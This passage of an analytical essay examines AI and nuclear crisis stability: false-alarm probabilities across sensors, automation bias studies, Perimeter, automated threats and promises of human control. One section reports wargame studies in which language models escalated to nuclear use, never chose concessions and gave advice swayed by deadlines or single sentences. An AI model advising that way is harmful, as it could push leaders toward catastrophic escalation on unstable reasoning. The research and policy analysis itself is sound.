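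| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | One sensor gives an alarm | Two independent sensors give alarms | Two sensors that share half their false alarms give alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 95% |

In the last column, whatever fools the first sensor has a 50 percent chance of fooling the second. Even much less overlap weakens the evidence from two alarms. If only one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that always fooled both sensors, the chance of an attack after two alarms on a calm day would be 8 percent instead of 50 percent. The American two-sensor rule helps because different things fool a satellite and a radar, but if the same program interprets the data from both, a single flaw in it can produce two false alarms.

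Silence from a second sensor is also evidence against an attack. For the most fearful government in the table, silence from an independent sensor would cut the chance of an attack from 91 to 9 percent. That is below Schelling's 10 percent limit for an *h* of 0.9, so the government would wait. If the sensors shared half their false alarms, silence would cut the chance only to 17 percent, and the government would strike.

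### Errors that peacetime does not reveal

Ten years without an attack would show roughly how often the system gives false alarms, but not whether it detects 99 percent of attacks. Developers can't measure the detection rate because nobody has a set of real nuclear attacks to test the system on. Horowitz points out that they would have to train the software on simulated attacks, which increases the risk of a hidden flaw. The simulations would depend on their designers' guesses about how an enemy would attack, much as the KGB's VRYAN model depended on guesses about an enemy's reasons for attacking.

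The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, when both sides fly more missions, move more missiles and hold more exercises. If false alarms became twenty times as common, an alarm that officers judged 91 percent likely to be real, based on the peacetime rate, would be only 33 percent likely to be real.

Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, told Breaking Defense that AI systems are "terrible at adapting to novelty" and that he would expect one to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. His criticism is too sweeping for the general-purpose models of late 2026, which solve many unfamiliar problems, but it is a fair worry about a detector trained on simulated launches. Scharre adds that years of accurate results in peacetime could lead people to stop checking.

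An enemy might also deceive the system by hiding its launches or by causing so many false alarms that officers begin to ignore them. Horowitz notes that third parties could interfere too, so a country or group with no missiles of its own might fake an attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could hack an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

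AI errors can be hard to recognise because they often look plausible. In June 1980, officers could see that NORAD's sensors contradicted the display at Strategic Air Command. Software that merged all the data into one estimate with a confidence score could hide such a contradiction.

### AI as a filter for false alarms

AI could also make false alarms less dangerous. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more data, which might give leaders more time, although it might also report attacks that are not happening. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical AI adviser that gives leaders compelling evidence that an alert is false when they are short of time and overloaded with information. Such a program could check, for instance, whether the sun, the satellite and a bank of high cloud had lined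 up as they apparently did in September 1983.

Suppose the filter correctly dismisses 90 percent of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 1 percent of real ones. If the fearful government put the chance of a real attack at 91 percent, a dismissal would lower that estimate to 10 percent, while an alarm that passed the filter would raise it to 99 percent.

Reducing false alarms can also make a mistaken launch more likely, because the remaining false alarms are more convincing. Suppose a government puts the chance of an attack at one in 1,000 before any alarm and would launch only if it were 90 percent sure. With the original system, a single alarm would raise its estimate to 50 percent, so it would wait. If AI cut false alarms to one every 10,000 days, a single alarm would raise the estimate to 91 percent and the government would launch, although about one such alarm in eleven would be false.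 To avoid this, it would have to demand more certainty or keep requiring confirmation from a second sensor.

An attacker that knew about the filter would try to make its missiles look like something the filter screens out. Even when the filter is right, its output helps only if the people on duty believe it.

### Whether officers defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work that resembled their real jobs, the evidence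 of bias was much weaker or absent.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

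In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to get the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9 percent. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44 to 45 percent of trials, which is probably an overestimate. The cadets' figure is a share of 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. The same problem would make the figures for following wrong advice too low, particularly for the public, who made more mistakes in the practice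 rounds, so the cadets' advantage may be larger than it looks.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when they described the adviser as still in testing (4.6 percent). It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The advice was equally accurate under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting the description, although Kahn and colleagues see the result as well-calibrated trust. A missile-warning program could also be described as extensively tested because it had passed simulated tests.

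Serving soldiers may be more sceptical of AI than the literature assumes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on one study, but simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggest that people sometimes give an AI tool's data no weight.

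Distrusting an automated system can also cost lives. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

Armed forces can also build over-reliance on AI into their procedures. Early reports from Gaza described Israeli operators approving AI-suggested targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that Israel's use of the system reflected how much certainty its commanders had chosen to require. When an officer trusts a program because of an order rather than automation bias, the program's errors still get through.

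None of these experiments tested missile-warning crews. A crew that distrusted its AI software would be slower to believe a false alarm, but also slower to believe the software when it correctly identified an alarm as false.

### Language models as crisis advisers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are more likely to be used to summarise intelligence and suggest options than to watch for missiles. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models of the time escalated simulated crises, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found the models more aggressive. Those models are long out of date, but the second study is still one of the few direct comparisons with people.

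Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the list, even when it was losing.

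All-out nuclear war happened three times. Two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. In those games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In another game with the same scenario, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate.

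Time pressure seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. The game also encouraged escalation, because players won by gaining territory, one leader had a risk-tolerant personality, and some instructions warned that the opportunity might not come again.

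In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test with far more data. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

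The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counts games that include a nuclear attack, while Jensen and colleagues count individual answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from how Payne's game was set up.

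The answers also varied when the same question was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. An official who asked only once would not see that the answer could change.

The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But an analyst who had a model play North Korea in a wargame would see about three times as many nuclear moves as if it played the United States, and might take them as evidence about North Korea.

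Some prompts included extra sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, with no significant effect on the other five models. The sentences always appeared together, so it is unclear which one mattered. An official who thought the country was about to lose its retaliatory force might well describe the situation that way, and could then mistake the model's answer for independent support.

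Neither of the 2026 studies had people answer the same questions or play the same game, so neither can show whether the models are more aggressive than real officials. Both tested the models alone, without the documents, instructions and human review that a defence ministry would add. All the models are also older than the best ones available in late 2026. The results are good evidence that a deadline, a single sentence or chance can change a model's advice, but they can't be used to estimate how often an AI adviser would lead a government into nuclear war.

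### What is known about Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating once the leadership is dead, is also called Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
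4. If the link was dead, the system gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

In Horowitz's slightly different version, based on most accounts, the system would notify the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would also fire rockets that transmitted the launch order.

Both versions leave the final decision to a person, so Perimeter was only partly automatic. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, are less cautious and write that Moscow "actually deployed" it. Horowitz's sources include 1990 and 1993 interviews with Soviet insiders, which can't show what Russia operates today.

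A system like this could make a crisis safer in one respect. Leaders who trust it have less reason to launch on warning, because retaliation no longer depends on their surviving. It also waits for nuclear explosions, so a false alarm from a satellite would not set it off. But its conditions could be met without a nuclear attack. Conventional bombing could cut the link to the leadership and shake the ground, which would leave the radiation sensors as the main safeguard. The official in the bunker might have little information beyond what the system reported.

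The United States has automated less of the process. A person must issue the launch order, which machines then transmit. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that America needs its own dead hand because hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave too little time to respond. That argument is weak for a country whose submarines can wait for orders, unless an enemy could destroy every means of sending those orders.

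### Threats that a machine would carry out

Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but a government could also use automation to make a threat more believable. A rival that can strike back may assume a nuclear threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would be close to suicidal. An automated system could carry out the threat without waiting for a person to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automating a launch to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

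An experiment in Britain tested the idea with a story about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants first read a vague Russian warning to NATO, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Vladimir Putin would make the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

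| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | No clear difference (both about 39%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | No clear difference (28% against 26%) |

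A second survey of about 1,060 members of the public used milder wording. Automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the research as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. The public did find them more credible, but the members of Parliament, who are much closer to real decisions, were more willing to back down without thinking a launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The effect was small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Everyone was also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system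 was switched on, which a government might doubt in a real crisis.

In the illustrative warning system, a machine that launched whenever one sensor gave an alarm would have a 3 percent chance of launching by mistake during a 30-day crisis. Requiring an alarm from a second sensor as well would reduce the chance only to 1.5 percent if that sensor shared half the first one's false alarms. If the two sensors were independent, the chance would be about 0.003 percent. The members of Parliament may therefore have been too relaxed about automation, since they saw little difference between a machine that acts on every alarm and a leader who can ask for more evidence.

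### What armed forces use in late 2026

AI is now common in conventional targeting. Kahn and colleagues report that in the 2026 war against Iran, American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which analyses images and other data to identify targets. When the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven earlier, twenty people performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most other military AI for decision support is still in development.

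Much less is public about nuclear forces. Many parts of nuclear command have been automated since the 1960s, but with conventional software. Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that the use of newer AI there was at too early a stage for anyone to measure its effect on stability. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises still allow AI in warning and advice, so the Pentagon's plan to use AI to combine warning data would be consistent with them.

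AI outside the nuclear system could affect a launch decision sooner than AI inside it. Suppose leaders read an intelligence summary written by a language model, conclude that a rival is hunting their submarines, and raise their estimate of the chance of an attack that day from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The next alarm from an old-fashioned radar would then seem 91 percent likely to be real instead of 50 percent, even though the warning system had not changed.

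## Choosing measures that make misjudgement less likely

More accurate radar does little for leaders who already expect an attack because of a bad intelligence summary. A remedy has to match the error, and correcting one error can cause another. If a rival really is following a country's submarines, reassuring its government would only make it overconfident. An assessor can ask four questions about any proposed measure:

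1. Does it reduce false fear, false confidence, or the misreading of a particular event?
2. Can the other side see whether the state is keeping to it?
3. How much military advantage does the state give up?
4. Would it hold in a crisis, when breaking it might be most useful?

### What a state can do alone

Press thinks a country can deter an attack without launch on warning or a build-up large enough to start an arms race, but it needs both mobile weapons and weapons in hardened sites. An attacker then has to solve two different problems, and its hunt for the mobile weapons may take long enough to reveal that a wider attack has begun. Press adds that a government with varied forces can feel safe enough not to assume the worst about every ambiguous sign.

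Having both submarines and mobile launchers protects a country against false confidence as well as false fear, because its government does not have to know which force is in danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has secretly learned to track the submarines, and an independent 10 percent chance that it can track the launchers. The chance that the country's whole deterrent could be tracked is then 1 percent, compared with 10 percent if it relied on submarines alone. The benefit shrinks if both forces get their orders through the same network.

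Better communications are therefore part of the same remedy. In the bottom row of the earlier table on combined attacks, a submarine had a 22.5 percent chance of receiving an order to fire. Adding two independent routes, each as unreliable as the first, would raise that chance to 53 percent. This would do little harm to a rival unless it was planning to cut the links.

Dropping launch on warning is harder to judge. It makes a false alarm much less dangerous, and Arms Control Today recommends that the major nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The United States could do so and still have about 1,000 warheads at sea even if it lost most of its silos. China would give up more, because its submarines are easier to find. A rival cannot see a change in a secret war plan, but this has an advantage, because an attacker would still have to worry that the silos might be empty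 when its warheads arrived. However, a frightened president could reverse the change in minutes. Storing warheads away from their missiles would be harder to reverse, but putting them back in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, wants every nuclear power to review its own systems for ways they could fail, which a government can start doing without negotiating with a rival. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes regular reviews of a country's whole nuclear system, meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. They cover safeguards such as coded locks on weapons and a rule that no one person can launch alone. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, also includes preventing use after a false warning of attack. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through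 Nuclear Failsafe*, calls such safeguards the best way to reduce the risk of nuclear blunders.

An American review that reported in 1992 shows what such a review can achieve. The committee, led by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, considered putting coded locks on nuclear weapons at sea. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the Pentagon appears to have finished fitting the locks to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, but its advice on them is still secret. The channel used to signal such a device could give an enemy a way to interfere with the missile. Press explains that this is partly why American nuclear missiles generally accept no outside signals in flight.

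Congress required another review in a law passed in December 2021, and that review ended in 2024. NTI now wants reviews to cover AI, including AI used for intelligence and targeting outside the nuclear command system. Reviews would then cover errors such as a language model's summary that makes a false alarm from an old radar look real. But a government cannot learn from a review whether a rival is following its submarines. Other countries also see little of the results, since much of even the 1992 report remains classified. Although these reviews do not reduce the fear of a disarming strike, the case for them is strong because they give up almost no military advantage and the repairs they lead to should last through a crisis.

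### Leaving the other side's forces alone

A state can also promise not to hunt its rival's retaliatory force. Horowitz warns that tracking a rival's submarines may appeal to a navy but could make the rival less sure it can retaliate. The two sides could agree on a sanctuary, an area of sea where neither looks for the other's missile submarines.

It is difficult to check whether another navy is staying out of a sanctuary. Suppose China thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an American submarine is inside its sanctuary, and its sensors have a 30 percent chance of detecting an intruder in a month. A month without a detection should lower China's estimate only to 15 percent. A sanctuary can also make things worse if the agreement collapses, because the hunter then knows where to look. In the earlier search example, finding a submarine took about twenty times as long in a million square km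 as in 50,000. A sanctuary therefore has to be large, but then the other navy has to stay out of more ocean, where attack submarines could shelter too.

Few governments would give up satellites to limit the tracking of mobile launchers, because they also use those satellites to watch for invasions and monitor ordinary military bases. Counting satellites also would not reveal improvements in the software that analyses their images. Drones are easier to restrict, because a country can sometimes see them and may be able to recover one that crashes.

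A rule keeping drones a minimum distance from nuclear sites would reduce the number of alarms but make each remaining alarm more frightening. Suppose a drone would appear near a site on 90 percent of days before a disarming strike and on 10 percent of ordinary days. A government that put the chance of a strike at 1 percent should raise it to about 8 percent when it sees a drone. If the rule cut ordinary visits to 1 percent of days, the same sighting should raise the estimate to about 48 percent. The rule is still worth having because it would cut ordinary sightings by nine-tenths, but it should include a way for countries to explain stray drones. It also binds only the countries that accept it, so an American promise to Russia would not have covered the Ukrainian drones that hit Russia's radars and bombers.

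Numerical arms control has become less reliable for a related reason. Press argues that equal cuts in nuclear forces used to be safe because they removed both silos and the weapons that could attack them. Accurate conventional missiles can now attack silos too, and nuclear cuts leave those missiles in place. Andreasen notes that New START, the last treaty limiting the size of American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026.

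Suppose two rivals each have 400 single-warhead missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two weapons. An attacker with only those missiles can attack 200 of its rival's silos. If it also has 200 suitable conventional missiles, it can attack 300. Now suppose both sides halve their nuclear forces but keep the conventional missiles. The attacker then has 400 weapons, enough for all 200 of its rival's remaining silos. A new treaty that counted only nuclear warheads could leave both governments more exposed.

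### The case for better disarming weapons

Some analysts reject restraint altogether. Lieber and Press argue that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons and avoid cutting its own arsenal, because nuclear deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent. If deterrence failed, they argue, destroying some of the enemy's missiles could save American cities. Press adds that accurate weapons could do this with smaller explosions high enough above the ground to create little or no fallout.

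The best reply to Press uses dangers he lists. Vulnerable forces may tempt a rival to strike in a crisis, and fear of such a strike can cause arms races, higher alert levels and distrust. A simple calculation can weigh these dangers against the benefit of losing fewer cities. If better weapons would cut American losses in a nuclear war from 20 cities to two, they reduce expected losses as long as they make war less than ten times as likely. If they would only cut losses to ten cities, they must less than double the chance of war. Nobody can measure that chance well, but the second condition is much harder to be sure of than the first.

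The rival can also cancel the gain by building more warheads. Destroying 90 percent of China's arsenal in 2020 would have left about 20 warheads. If China has 600, an attack would have to destroy 97 percent to leave the same number. Lieber and Press could answer that China might have expanded its arsenal even if the United States had shown restraint, which is plausible if Zhao is right about Xi's political motives.

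The argument for counterforce is stronger against North Korea than against Russia. North Korea's arsenal is small enough that an attack might prevent most of the damage it could do, whereas Russia would still have hundreds of warheads after losing 90 percent of them. But counterforce also looks most dangerous in a crisis with a country whose arsenal is as small as North Korea's, because its leaders have the most reason to fire early if they expect to lose everything.

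### Notices, hotlines and rules for drones

Advance notice of missile launches and exercises is easy to give and addresses the specific risk that a harmless event will be mistaken for an attack. It can fail, as it did in 1995, when notice of a Norwegian rocket launch reached Russia but not the radar crews. A government planning a surprise attack could also send a false notice. Warning officers should therefore use a notice to explain only what it describes, such as one rocket on a stated path, and not several missiles heading elsewhere. For an exercise like Able Archer, the most useful notice would describe what had changed since the previous year.

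Hotlines have a similar limit. A leader who calls to say "that was an accident" gives the other side little reason to believe it, because an attacker would say the same. A call is more useful if it includes something the other side can check. An American commander could report that a drone's navigation had failed, give its expected course, invite China to shoot it down and recall the other drones nearby. China could see within minutes whether the others were turning back.

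Washington and Beijing have agreed to work on such channels. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's September visit to the United States. They include a channel for AI incidents, and the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That agreement does not yet give commanders a working line, and even a good one would help little with a submarine-launched missile that arrives in ten minutes.

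Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union notified each other and shared information about naval movements. He thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The new agreement would encourage countries to share information about the autonomous systems they use, particularly in the field, so that a rival is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

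The main difficulty is that nobody can see from outside how autonomous a drone is, or prove that its software failed. Sharing enough detail to prove a failure might reveal what the drone can do, or help the rival improve its own. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant to stop escalation, but peacetime habits would still help officers recognise an ordinary fault. He thinks the easiest information to share would be safety methods that do not make weapons more capable, as with coded locks, though it is unclear how to do this for AI.

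### What governments have promised about human control

Governments have made different promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and summaries often leave out the differences. The most detailed promise is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise by the United States and China is in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary contained a similar statement.

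| Date and countries | Words used | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: Britain, France and the United States | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint written paper |
| November 2024: United States and China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Written American account, echoed in China's |
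| September 2026: United States and China | A dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", and a channel for AI incidents | Written Chinese list, with no promise about human control |
| November 2026: United States and China | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | Spoken account by an American official |

The official was Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement on CNBC after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The words in the table are from The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Both articles rely on Bessent's spoken account. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government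 has explained how the agreement would work.

The 2022 promise is broader than the 2024 one because the word "informing" covers important steps before the decision, such as judging whether a warning is real. Under the 2024 wording, a country could let software assess an attack without any officer checking the assessment, as long as a person then decided whether to fire. Bessent's version covers all military decisions, but someone can be "involved" without being in control. He was speaking in an interview, so his exact words deserve little weight.

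The 2024 statement by the United States and China that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons still has some value. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before, and *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls it a valuable first step. The statement could make it harder for officials in either country to argue for an automatic launch system. But governments have not agreed on what human control means. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to enforce the principle, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Russia says human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but has opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control"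 in international agreements because international law does not define it.

A rival cannot inspect the software that would show whether a country is keeping its promise. Horowitz also expects governments that doubt their ability to retaliate, whose promises would matter most, to be less willing to sign, because they may see the most benefit in an automatic response.

### Why a human decision is not enough

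A president who personally decides whether to launch may still be acting on false information. Suppose a program combines all the satellite and radar data and reports a 95 percent chance of attack. If the president sees nothing else and would launch at 90 percent or above, the result is the same as if a machine had been set to launch at that threshold. The president adds a safeguard only if they know something the program does not or have a reason to doubt it. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov doubted a warning because the reported attack was too small to make sense. Automation bias makes people less likely to question a program, but even an officer without that bias cannot check data they have not been shown.

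Requiring a human decision does not give leaders more time to make it. If a submarine-launched missile arrives in ten minutes, the president's briefing ends too late to save the silo-based missiles. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that it is unclear what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

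In the 2022 paper, the three governments partly recognise this, as they also say they have procedures to give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider their options, but they do not say how much time that is. A more useful promise would set a minimum time, or require an officer to see the separate sensor readings before any recommendation reaches the president. Arms Control Today proposes talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop a program from raising an alert by itself, but a president could still believe the program's output.

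### Applying the questions to a submarine-tracking network

Suppose the United States plans to lay listening devices across the Miyako Strait, one of the routes from China's coastal waters to the Pacific. The navy wants warning of attack submarines that could threaten its aircraft carriers. But the devices would also detect missile submarines, and China might think the network was for hunting them. Covering the 250 km strait against slow submarines could take between two and 25 seabed arrays, given the detection ranges in Stefanick's study. American officials consider promising not to follow any missile submarine the network detects.

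One detection does not make a submarine easy to destroy, because a day later it could be anywhere in about 180,000 square km. China would therefore be wrong to fear that the network alone could disarm it. But much of that fear would be justified if American attack submarines were waiting on the far side, since they could pick up each boat as it came through. For this reason, the promise would do more to protect China's submarines than a limit on the number of listening devices.

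China might find the devices on the seabed, but it could easily miss a quiet American submarine following one of its own. It could make a rough check by counting American attack submarines in port. If satellite images showed 30 of the 50 in port, at most 20 could be following Chinese submarines. That would not prove that none were, and China would also have to consider the submarines of America's allies.

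The United States would still have warning of attack submarines but would lose an early chance to sink China's missile submarines. That chance is of little use unless the United States could also destroy China's silos and mobile launchers, though an American government committed to limiting damage from a nuclear attack might still want it.

The weakest point of a promise not to follow China's missile submarines is that it might not hold in a crisis. These submarines are easiest to follow as they leave port, so commanders would want to break the promise just as China began sending them to sea. China would expect this and might not trust the promise when it needed reassurance most.

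The United States would also have to decide whether to reveal the network. If it did, Chinese submarines might avoid the strait or use decoys, and the navy would get less warning. If China instead discovered the network during a confrontation over Taiwan, it might conclude that its submarines had been exposed for years and that it had only hours to respond. It would be safer for the United States to build the network only if the warning would still be worth having once China knew about it, to tell China in peacetime, and to keep attack submarines from waiting beyond the network. China should keep enough weapons on land to retaliate even if the United States broke its promise to hold those submarines back.
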